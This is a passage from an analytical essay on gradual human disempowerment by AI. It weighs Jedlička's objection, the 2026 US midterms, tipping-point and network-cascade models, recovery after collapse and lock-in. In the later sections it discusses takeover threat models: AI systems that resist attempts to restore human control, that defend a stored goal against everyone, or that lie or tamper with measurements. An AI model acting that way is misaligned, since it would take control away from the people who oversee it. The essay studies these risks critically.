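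Kulveit and colleagues list interactions between systems among the things researchers still need to track. They suggest looking for early signs of feedback loops, studying how much AI takes part in lobbying and financial regulation, and examining earlier technological transitions.

If a round lasts a year, it could take decades for it to become obvious whether *g* is above or below 1. Over the first ten rounds, counting the original harm as the first, the total is about 8 units if *g* is 0.95 and 12.6 if it is 1.05. With noisy data, few people could confidently tell the two cases apart. By the fiftieth round, the totals are about 18 and 209, and the difference would be unmistakable.

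### Jedlička's objection

The formula treats *g* as fixed, but people react to harm. This is the main criticism of both theories made by Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that reinforces risks and leaves out feedback that would hold them back. In both accounts, he says, people only look on while society slides towards disaster. He calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow.

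His critique starts from the claim that people respond to what they believe is happening, which may differ from what is happening. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the public's response to a company's layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whether people blame AI for them. A forecast of AI's effects can change those effects, because people who believe it may organize to prevent them.

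Beliefs then lead to mobilization. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Marx's analysis of industrial society gave workers' movements a programme and their opponents something to organize against. Jedlička sees early signs of similar mobilization in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage models with corrupted training data, and the American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than the people earlier machines displaced.

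He expects opposing groups to form. People whose jobs and incomes depend on AI companies could become "AI-loyalists", while those who lost work or independence could join a resistance movement. Their conflict might change how societies use AI, or whether societies keep developing it.

Adoption will also be uneven. Jedlička thinks Europe's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. The United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early decisions can keep countries on different paths for a long time, as the choice of railway gauge did in the nineteenth century. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", the words Kulveit and colleagues use.

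Resistance can be personal as well as political. An AI system that guides a person's choices too closely may provoke *reactance*, psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. But people also become attached to machines. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and drew comfort from them when separated from their mothers.

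He calls the most dramatic possible reaction a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development beyond which society would change profoundly. In a social singularity, people's expectation of that threshold causes an upheaval large enough to redirect AI development before anyone reaches it, so the technological singularity might never happen.

### Does resistance make the theories less likely?

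Jedlička is right that neither theory explains how political conflict over AI would unfold, but he overstates the case in saying that they leave out correction. Kulveit and colleagues discuss checks and balances at length and argue that these could fail, though they also think people can still intervene. Kasirzadeh assumes in the fourth step that society can correct itself at first and gradually loses that ability. The disagreement is about whether correction would be strong enough and come early enough.

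The total harm can depend heavily on when people organize. Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 1.2 until they organize and 0.7 afterwards. The total harm is 7 units if they organize after three rounds and 38 if they organize after ten. The later response still stops the process, but the total harm is more than five times as large. It might not work at all if the first ten rounds had taken away people's means of organizing.

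The best reply to Jedlička is that his examples of resistance come from societies that needed people's work. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts, and socialist parties grew among workers whose labour kept factories running. The gradual disempowerment argument predicts that this leverage will shrink. Even with that leverage, the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only a short-lived effect, as Jedlička acknowledges.

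Uneven adoption may not protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which limit AI to preserve human influence could fall behind those that don't, leaving the strongest economies in the countries whose people are most disempowered. Restricting AI also doesn't ensure that people control their government. China, for example, could restrict AI tightly without giving its citizens any more influence.

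Backlash can also do damage. A mass movement that halts automation would be a correction to gradual disempowerment, but under the accumulative hypothesis it could be another source of strain, particularly if it turned violent or half the country opposed it. Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker. Backlash could therefore lower the chance of permanent disempowerment while raising the chance of a collapse.

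Jedlička accepts much of this. He says that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or settle a society's course permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have usually corrected themselves after earlier inventions, but only those that did so survived to observe the pattern, and none of them faced a technology more intelligent than people. He doesn't claim to predict what will happen. His argument makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but leaves open how often resistance would succeed.

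### What happened in 2026

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were a partial test of whether harms from AI provoke correction. Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, higher electricity bills near data centres and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, including on how the military uses AI in planning and what limits apply. Congress may struggle to get answers because subpoenas are difficult to enforce, according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026).

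Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But in *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both could be right, because a voter angry about data centres may have planned to vote for the same party anyway.

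The local results are clearer. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and Gage reports that 40 went against the industry. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned US data centre capacity.

State legislatures had already acted. In July, Illinois became the third state with a broad safety law for the most advanced AI models, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have yearly audits from 2028. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate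 danger. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois law would not cover most of the harms in either theory. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. If a model wrongly refused credit to a million people over five years, no single incident would meet the definition. The law could still prevent a disaster that might trigger a collapse, but it doesn't require auditors to look for slow damage or for links between harms.

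Some schools tried to withdraw from AI directly. On 2 September, New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI use by nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of its enrolment (Klein, 2026, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*). A week later, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reported that switching off generative AI across a whole district was very difficult and perhaps impossible. Google then announced plans for an on/off switch (Jiang, 2026, *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*). The switch should help schools carry out their decisions, but it also shows how much they depend on a supplier to do so. Not all schools wanted to withdraw, and some districts asked for more resources to adopt AI safely (Merod, 2026, *A summer of AI bans in schools*).

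### The pressures that continued

AI companies and investors spent heavily to prevent some of these responses. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry-backed super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, tried to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says these groups changed tactics when they met opposition from both parties. The largest industry network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

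By Gage's count, however, groups that wanted more safety rules or less corporate power over AI spent $44.4 million, while groups that wanted fewer rules spent $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the main network that supported safety rules, so an AI company's wealth helped pay for the campaign to regulate AI companies. This fits the claim that links between the economy and the state are neutral, but it also means that part of the correction depended on a company that could withdraw its support.

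Despite the defeats, Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028, and it finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent. Gage also warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of a Democratic wave, which would have defeated many of the same candidates. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition and Congress to pass a strong safety bill early in 2027, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature.

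Delegation to AI also continued. For example, Anthropic extended its automated checks to most of its Claude apps in the month before the election. The campaign issues that WilmerHale lists were harms people could see, whereas handing decisions to AI often saves people time and so gives them less reason to protest. One group of campaigners did focus on who controls AI, and every candidate they targeted lost, but most of those candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

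### Would people still be able to respond?

The events of 2026 count against any version of the theories in which people passively accept AI. Voters, legislators and school officials objected within a few years of its widespread adoption, and some of them won. But nobody knows how much harm these responses will prevent, so we can't tell from them whether *g* is above or below 1. The responses also came while the American economy still needed most of its workers. Whether people could respond the same way later depends on what gave each response its force.

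| Response | What gave it force | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting out members of Congress | Elections that officials and police respect | Leaders who no longer need those officials or police |
| Rejecting data centres | Local control over land | A state or federal law that overrides local decisions |
| Auditing AI developers | Auditors who understand the models and a state willing to impose fines | Auditors who rely on the developers' own AI, or a weaker federal law that replaces state rules |
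| Keeping AI out of classrooms | Teachers who can work without it and software that still functions | Schools that lose those teachers, or software with no off switch |
| Striking over AI | Employers who need the strikers' work | AI that can do the work |

Only the strike depends directly on the need for human labour. The others rely on legal powers that people could keep after their work had lost its value, which supports Jedlička's argument. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these powers could become ineffective once a government no longer needed human police and officials.

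More informative evidence would come from places where people have already lost some of their leverage. If AI replaced most workers in one industry, researchers could study whether the former workers still won protection through elections and courts, and how they fared compared with workers who could still strike. The test would be incomplete, because the former workers would have allies in industries that still needed people.

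## When weakened societies collapse and whether they recover

A society can lose much of its ability to correct mistakes and still function for decades. Under the accumulative hypothesis, this loss leads to existential catastrophe only if the society eventually collapses and the survivors can never rebuild. Research on ecosystems, networks and ancient states offers some evidence about how collapses begin, but much less about whether a collapse could be permanent.

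### A collapse in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability, and rights violations.

By 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Fabricated videos and personalized propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch people so closely that many censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth.

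An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

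Kasirzadeh supports some parts of this story with evidence and simply assumes others.

| Part of the scenario | Support she offers | What she assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Lost privacy and trust | Spyware scandals in Greece and Poland, and research on self-censorship | Courts and voters don't reverse the trend by 2040 |
| Economic instability | Research on automation and on chain reactions in automated trading | Two fifths of jobs disappear and few new ones replace them |
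| Blackouts | Research on how one power station's failure can spread through a grid | A single attack succeeds on three continents |
| Failed response and war | Her argument that separate harms make each other worse | Governments can't cooperate even to restore electricity |
| No recovery | A comparison with the rapid spread of COVID-19 | The survivors never rebuild |

The last assumption matters most, and Kasirzadeh states it cautiously. She describes recovery in the scenario as "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, not a certainty.

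### A simple model of a tipping point

The cyberattack is so destructive because it hits a society that is already weak. A standard equation shows how gradual weakening can lead to sudden failure:

dx/dt = r + x − x<sup>3</sup>

Here *x* is how well society functions, and dx/dt is how fast *x* is changing. The variable *r* is the support society receives, for example from competent institutions, spare capacity and outside help. The model is only illustrative, since nobody has measured *x* or *r* for a real society.

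When *r* is 0, *x* can settle at 1, a healthy state, or at −1, a collapsed one. The dividing line between them is 0. Society recovers if a shock leaves it above that line and collapses if the shock pushes it below, so a healthy society can survive any shock smaller than 1. As support falls, the healthy state and the dividing line move closer together.

| Support (r) | Healthy state | Dividing line | Shock that causes collapse | Recovery rate |
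|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The recovery rate measures how quickly society recovers from a small disturbance. At a rate of 2, society regains half of what it lost in about 0.35 units of time. At a rate of 0.19, this takes about 3.7 units, more than ten times as long.

Between the first row and the second, society functions only about a fifth less well, but a shock less than half as large could cause it to collapse. Someone who judged society's health by its everyday performance would therefore underestimate the danger.

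If support falls below about −0.385, the healthy state disappears and society collapses even without a shock. Raising support back to −0.3, or even to 0, does not undo the collapse, because the collapsed state is stable at those levels too. Society recovers by itself only once support exceeds +0.385. Scientists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

Even in this model, people can reverse a collapse. They could raise *r* far enough, or make one large effort to lift *x* over the dividing line, perhaps with help from abroad. The collapse is permanent only if neither is ever possible, and the equation doesn't imply that. A collapse might destroy the means of raising support, since the engineers who could restart a power grid need food, fuel and telephones that depend on electricity. But this is a claim about engineering and supplies, and it needs separate evidence.

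### Can anyone see a tipping point coming?

The falling recovery rate could serve as an early warning. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate may show the same warning signs as they approach a tipping point, although predicting the point itself is extremely difficult.

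The signs appear because a system that recovers slowly has not fully recovered from one disturbance when the next arrives. Its condition varies more, and successive measurements are more alike. In the model, if small random disturbances stay the same size while the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.86, the variance of *x* rises by a factor of about 2.3, and the correlation between measurements half a unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.65. Researchers call this pattern critical slowing down.

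There is some evidence from human history that societies lose resilience before they undergo major change. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) studied eight centuries of yearly records of climate and construction in what is now the southwestern United States. A loss of resilience preceded four of the five major changes in beliefs, social practices, art and architecture during that period.

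This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew when the changes had happened. A government that wanted a forecast would also need to know how often the same signs appear when no collapse follows. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that chance fluctuations can produce the same statistical patterns as a real approach to a tipping point. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if a suspect is guilty with the chance that the suspect is guilty, given the evidence.

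As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are approaching collapse, and a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of those 20 and in 20 per cent of the other 980. The sign will give 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones. It detects most of the systems in danger, but only about one in thirteen of its warnings is correct.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in honeybee colonies. It confirmed that standard models of bee colonies predict slower recovery before a collapse. In a simulation of 10,000 days, the warning signs were statistically significant, but detecting them reliably required longer and more frequent measurements than beekeepers usually have. In temperature records from real hives, the signs appeared but did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed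 from those that survived. A fall in average temperature predicted collapse slightly better, but still only modestly.

Societies are probably harder to monitor than beehives. Researchers can compare many colonies, but they have only one global economy to study. Social systems also have many interacting parts, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several variables, the usual warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning signals*, a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), found that some abrupt changes have no warning signs, and that some systems recover more slowly from disturbances without changing abruptly.

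*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) distinguishes tipping caused by a gradual change in conditions from tipping caused by random shocks or by conditions that change too fast. Critical slowing down applies to the gradual kind. In the 2040 scenario, slow recovery from small blackouts might show that society had become fragile, but not when the cyberattack would come.

### How failures spread between networks

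The equation treats society as a single system, but the 2040 scenario depends on failures spreading from the power grid to markets, hospitals and governments. The best-known model of this kind of spread is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009). The model has two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them, in which each station needs one particular computer and each computer needs one particular station.

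Suppose some power stations fail. The computers that depend on them fail too, which breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop working, and so do the power stations that depend on those computers. This breaks up the power network further, and the process continues until the failures stop spreading or no large part of either network still works.

Dependence makes both networks much more fragile. In a single random network where each point has four connections on average, a large connected part survives until about 75 per cent of the points have failed. If two such networks depend on each other, both collapse once about 39 per cent of the points in one of them have failed. The collapse is also more abrupt. A single network shrinks steadily towards nothing as damage increases, but the linked pair can still have about 31 per cent of its points working just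 before the threshold and almost none just after it.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a design that protects a single network can make linked networks more fragile. A single network withstands random failures better if a few of its points have very many connections, because these hubs hold it together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected point in the other and fail along with it. Linked networks with such hubs are therefore more vulnerable than those without them, given the same average number of connections.

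A later paper with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of one power station blacks out more than half of a system. Points in the original research's model fail because they lose something they need, which resembles what happens when hospitals lose power in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She cites the research as showing how local failures overload other components, but nothing in the model is overloaded.

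The model exaggerates the danger in some ways because it assumes that each point depends completely on one other point and that nobody repairs anything. A hospital with its own generator depends less on the grid, and engineers can reconnect some areas while others are still failing. Cascades also take more steps when the initial damage is close to the threshold, so in borderline cases operators might have time to cut the links between networks, unless the steps are only seconds apart.

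Because the model leaves out repair, it can't show how long a failure would last. In March 2021, one container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and disrupted trade around the world, but ships were moving through the canal again within a week.

### Past collapses did not end humanity

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have often collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent loss. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* reports that premodern societies lasted a median of about 200 years, and mentions the Western Roman Empire, the Maya and Minoan Crete among those that collapsed. Other societies outlived or replaced each of them.

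Historians use "collapse" for something much milder than an existential catastrophe. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity (Roman, *Theories and Models*). That definition doesn't require most people to die or the loss to last. The city of Rome didn't regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s, but for much of the intervening time other parts of Europe and Asia were inventing, trading and building.

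Kasirzadeh replies that modern civilization is far more interconnected than any in the past. COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The collapse of one region or sector could spread similarly.

This is a good reason to expect that a modern collapse could be global. A global collapse would also remove one important means of recovery, because no country would be able to help another. Hiroshima regained its former population within about a decade of the atomic bombing, but it could draw food, materials and people from the rest of Japan.

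However, interconnection doesn't explain why a global collapse would be permanent. COVID-19 spread worldwide, and the world recovered from most of the economic disruption within a few years. Scientists also used international connections to share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines. The connections that spread failures can also carry repair crews, spare parts and knowledge, at least while some region still has them to send.

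A weakened society might also find recovery harder because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, the same institutions and infrastructure may both prevent catastrophes and support recovery, and preparations for recovery have to begin beforehand. For example, if years of distrust and neglect had weakened emergency services, a collapse could be more likely and survivors could have fewer supplies and plans. Inequality could do similar damage. In a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, Luke Kemp connects fragility with inequality and with elites who extract wealth from everyone else. Wealth ownership in the 2040 scenario is extremely unequal.

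Extinction would require much more than a collapse, because people live in so many different environments. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh considers even a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, although he cites an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people. He thinks extinction is more plausible when several threats combine, such as when engineered diseases strike a population already short of food. The pathogens and wars in Kasirzadeh's scenario are therefore more relevant to extinction than the blackout that starts the collapse.

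### What rebuilding would require

*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) roughly estimates how long survivors would need to rebuild an industrial society. It divides the process into three stages and bases the estimate for each on how long that stage took in the past.

| Stage | Estimated time in good conditions | How often it happened before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering to early farming | About 2,000 years, or perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Only after nearly 200,000 years of modern humans |
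| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | About 2,500 years | Many times, including independently in China, Europe and the Americas |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | About 500 years | Arguably once, in Britain, before spreading elsewhere |

The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn calls these figures educated guesses. The second figure comes from a study of 23 regional histories, but the third relies mainly on a chart of how many people worked in farming. Survivors of a modern collapse would also probably start well beyond the first stage, because many would know how to farm and still have tools, buildings and books.

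Jehn thinks survivors would likely recover to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years if the environment is not too badly damaged. He is much less sure that they would industrialize again. Coal powered the first industrial revolution, and miners have already used up much of what is easy to reach. But survivors could melt down already refined metal, and they would know from the ruins that machines and electric light were possible.

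A forum essay called *irrecoverable collapse* argues that nobody should take recovery for granted. It draws on recent work by economists who doubt that populations naturally grow back after a disaster and argue that technological progress depends on having many people. Recovery time depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a catastrophe killed 99 per cent of humanity and left 80 million people. If the population then grew by 1 per cent a year, it would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1 per cent, it would take about 4,600. If the population instead shrank by 0.5 per cent a year, fewer than 10,000 people would remain after about 1,800 years.

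The essay also leaves open whether wood charcoal could replace coal, and it discusses whether survivors would still have the scientific knowledge they needed. Engineers can already store data for very long periods in quartz glass or dehydrated DNA, but there has been little research on how to make such an archive understandable to people who have no computers and whose language and culture have changed over centuries. An AI-dependent society might have a related problem if it kept its practical knowledge mainly in systems that stopped working when the power failed.

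Experience of recovery may also matter. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) uses radiocarbon dates to trace population declines over the past 30,000 years. Jehn reports that most populations recovered within 100 to 500 years, and that those that had declined more often tended to recover faster. Riris and colleagues suggest that survivors learned more about their land and strengthened the networks through which they shared knowledge. Modern societies have little experience of recovering from such declines, so they might recover more slowly.

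### What could prevent recovery for ever?

All these difficulties could delay rebuilding, but a collapse would be permanent only if rebuilding failed everywhere. Industrialization had to start only once, in Britain, to spread to other countries. China later reduced the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in just 50 years, partly by using technology that other countries had developed. A region that rebuilt successfully could likewise help or conquer the rest.

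Suppose ten separate regions survive a collapse, and each has a 50 per cent chance of never rebuilding. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. If the same factor decides the outcome everywhere, such as whether an industrial revolution is possible without cheap coal, the probability is 50 per cent. An obstacle that every region shares is therefore far more dangerous than many local ones.

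Survivors would also have a very long time to rebuild. If they had a 1 per cent chance of rebuilding an industrial society in any century, they would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years and a 99 per cent chance within 50,000. They might die out first, but ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. At that rate, the survivors would have only about a 1 per cent chance of dying out before they rebuilt.

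That estimate may not apply to the survivors of a modern collapse, who could be few and live with a damaged climate or engineered diseases. If their yearly risk of extinction were 100 times higher, they would be slightly more likely to die out than to rebuild. And if some shared obstacle made rebuilding impossible, they would not recover however long they survived.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* combines research on how the global system creates risks with research on the worst possible outcomes. On that approach, changes that cause no trouble today also deserve attention if they would keep survivors from recovering later. For example, burning the last accessible coal, or abandoning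 simple technologies such as hand-operated water pumps once AI-run systems work better, could prolong a collapse even though it wouldn't cause one.

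## What would make a loss of human influence permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way left to win back control from whoever, or whatever, now holds it. This differs from recovery after a collapse, when survivors have to rebuild what they lost, because people who have lost their influence may still have working power grids and full shops.

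### How past regimes ended

People have lost control of their governments many times and have usually regained some of it. A few dictatorships have lasted for generations (the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948), but most have fallen to some combination of five causes, all of which advanced AI could weaken.

| Cause | Example | How AI could remove it | What could still go wrong for the regime |
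|---|---|---|---|
| Outside rivals | Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany in 1945 | A regime with a large lead in AI conquers or deters every rival | A rival catches up |
| Death and succession | Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after the dictator Francisco Franco died | AI systems that don't age go on enforcing a ruler's wishes | Heirs gain access to the systems and change their goals |
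| Internal defection | Army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 | Automated forces have no officers who might change sides | Engineers or hackers take over the forces |
| Economic failure | Shortages and debt weakened the Soviet Union before it broke up in 1991 | AI keeps the economy productive without willing workers | The systems pursue badly chosen targets |
| Revolt | Mass protests helped to drive Ferdinand Marcos from power in the Philippines in 1986 | Surveillance stops protests before they spread | The surveillance fails, or its operators sympathize with the protesters |

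These causes often worked together. In the Philippines, crowds surrounded the camps of soldiers who had turned against Marcos and shielded them from troops still loyal to him. If his forces had been automated, there would have been no defectors for the crowds to protect, so a regime that removes one cause can also weaken another.

To last for ever, a regime would have to remove nearly everything that could end it. In a made-up example, five causes each have a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, so the regime lasts about 20 years on average. If AI removed four of those causes completely, the average would rise only to 100 years. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, the regime would have to reduce the total risk to about one in ten million a year.

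Oppressive institutions have also ended without the government falling. Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, after defeat in the Crimean War had persuaded many officials that serfdom was holding the country back. Competition with other states helped the serfs, but it might not help people once AI did the work and the fighting.

### Storing and enforcing a goal

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that stays extremely hard to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make an extreme form of it technically possible. A church or political party passes on its aims through people, who interpret them differently, grow old and are replaced by successors with their own ideas. A computer, by contrast, can store a goal exactly and copy it as often as necessary.

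Copying protects a goal very effectively against random damage. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between inspections. If an institution keeps 11 independent copies and restores any that disagree with the majority, the chance that most of them become corrupted before the next inspection is about one in two billion.

Even with an exact record of the goal, someone has to apply it to situations its writers never imagined, as judges do with an old constitution. The institution could also store an AI system that understood the goal, and consult a fresh copy whenever a new question arose. Other AI systems could enforce the answers, check one another for changes in behaviour and replace any that had changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed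 to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

This argument assumes that AI can do everything the institution needs, including research, repairs and warfare, and that engineers can make it pursue a chosen goal reliably. Current alignment methods can't guarantee that reliability. Copying wouldn't help if the original system had learned the goal incorrectly, since all 11 copies would have the same error. Even then, people might not regain their influence, because the institution might defend the mistaken goal just as well.

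Kulveit has raised the related problem that people's values conflict. An AI system that tried to work out what such values imply could reach almost any conclusion, so a stored goal might determine much less about the future than the people who wrote it expected.

Rulers might also not want lock-in even if they could have it, because they would lose their own power to change the arrangement. Some would accept this to bind their successors. Others would keep a way to alter the system, which an heir or a rebel could later use.

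The argument fits deliberate tyranny better than gradual disempowerment, in which nobody chooses a goal for the world. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has described how gradual disempowerment might lead to tyranny. In his scenario, a government starts using an AI system slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to prioritize world peace, others want them to prioritize national interests, and they settle on a muddled compromise. Factions then compete to rewrite the instructions, until the system mainly promotes the growth of one power structure and everyone else is permanently marginalized. Nobody plans the overall outcome, but the final instructions could be as durable as if someone had planned it.

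### Four degrees of reversibility

"Irreversible" can mean several things, and the accounts of gradual disempowerment don't all support the same one.

| What reversal would take | Example | Accounts that reach this degree |
|---|---|---|
| Time and money | Banks that have dismissed their loan officers train new ones | Growing dependence on AI and loss of skill |
| Action by many firms or states together | Every country would like to automate more slowly, but none dares to do so alone | Kulveit and colleagues' argument from competition; Davidson's story of moderately misaligned AI |
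| The consent of those who hold power | The owners of automated industries and armies could restore free elections but prefer not to | Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse"; Davidson's rule by a few; Christiano's "whimper", in which AI systems hold the power |
| Nothing anyone could do | AI systems defend a stored goal against everybody, including the heirs of the people who chose it | Deliberate lock-in; gradual disempowerment that ends in extinction |

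If restoring human control requires joint action, it can be delayed for a long time without becoming impossible. Suppose 20 governments must all agree to restore it, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing. Each attempt has a 12 per cent chance of success. If they try again every ten years with the same odds, they have about an even chance of succeeding within five or six attempts. The loss becomes permanent only if the odds get steadily worse, for example because each delay leaves governments more dependent on their AI systems.

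If people could regain influence only with the consent of the powerful, the loss would last as long as the powerful refused. With a 1 per cent chance each year that they gave way, out of generosity, fear or a quarrel among themselves, people would have a 63 per cent chance of regaining influence within a century. Rulers who used AI to lock in their power could bring that chance close to zero. The best technical argument for permanence therefore supports Davidson's fear of rule by a few more directly than it supports the claim that all of humanity would lose control.

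Kulveit and colleagues call the disempowerment they describe permanent, but the mechanisms they explain in most detail, competition and the loss of bargaining power, could just make reversal depend on joint action or the consent of the powerful. To show that the disempowerment would be permanent, they would also need to explain why people could never act jointly or obtain that consent. Christiano does give a reason, which is that the AI systems he describes resist, but it assumes the kind of misalignment that the argument for gradual disempowerment was meant to avoid assuming.

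### Would some people keep control?

Several researchers think the process is real but would stop before everyone lost power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes remedies in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, but doubts that the problem would cause a huge number of deaths.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt argued that the problem "won't be existential" if engineers can make each AI system faithfully serve the person it works for, without much extra cost. He expects that shareholders, directors and politicians would then ask AI advisers whether a planned change would take away their power, and would reject it if so. Davidson's argument relies partly on leaders' ability to negotiate with one another, but Greenblatt thinks ordinary selfishness would be enough to keep at least some people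 in charge. He accepts that this would be little comfort to everyone else.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, also expects power to become concentrated in a few people, or in AI systems that are more plainly misaligned. He doubts that all humans would lose power as long as three conditions hold:

- AI systems are aligned well enough that their developers can easily prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements.
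- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before people are confident that the systems share human values.
- No world war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources.

While these conditions hold, owners and politicians can see what their AI systems are doing and change it. Roger thinks each condition could fail, and would rather protect them directly than try to reform society as a whole. He also concedes that a lost condition would be hard to restore, because the feedback between the economy, culture and the state would then work against people. He therefore accepts that a loss of human influence could be permanent, but attributes it to the failure of one of these conditions.

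One of Kulveit's co-authors mostly agreed about the conditions but could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of them failed completely. They expected the limit on AI rights to weaken first. People with close relationships with AI systems might support such rights, and so might companies that would profit if AI systems could own assets. Once AI systems held a large share of the world's property, people would find it much harder to take those rights away.

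Duvenaud answered Greenblatt with an analogy. Some monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and a few have honest human representatives who argue for their interests. Other people and companies care only about their own growth, and they become richer than the representatives because they don't look after any monkeys. They bid up the price of the forest and tax it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land, and then they run out of money for rent. The representatives never betray the monkeys, but they can't win enough resources to protect them.

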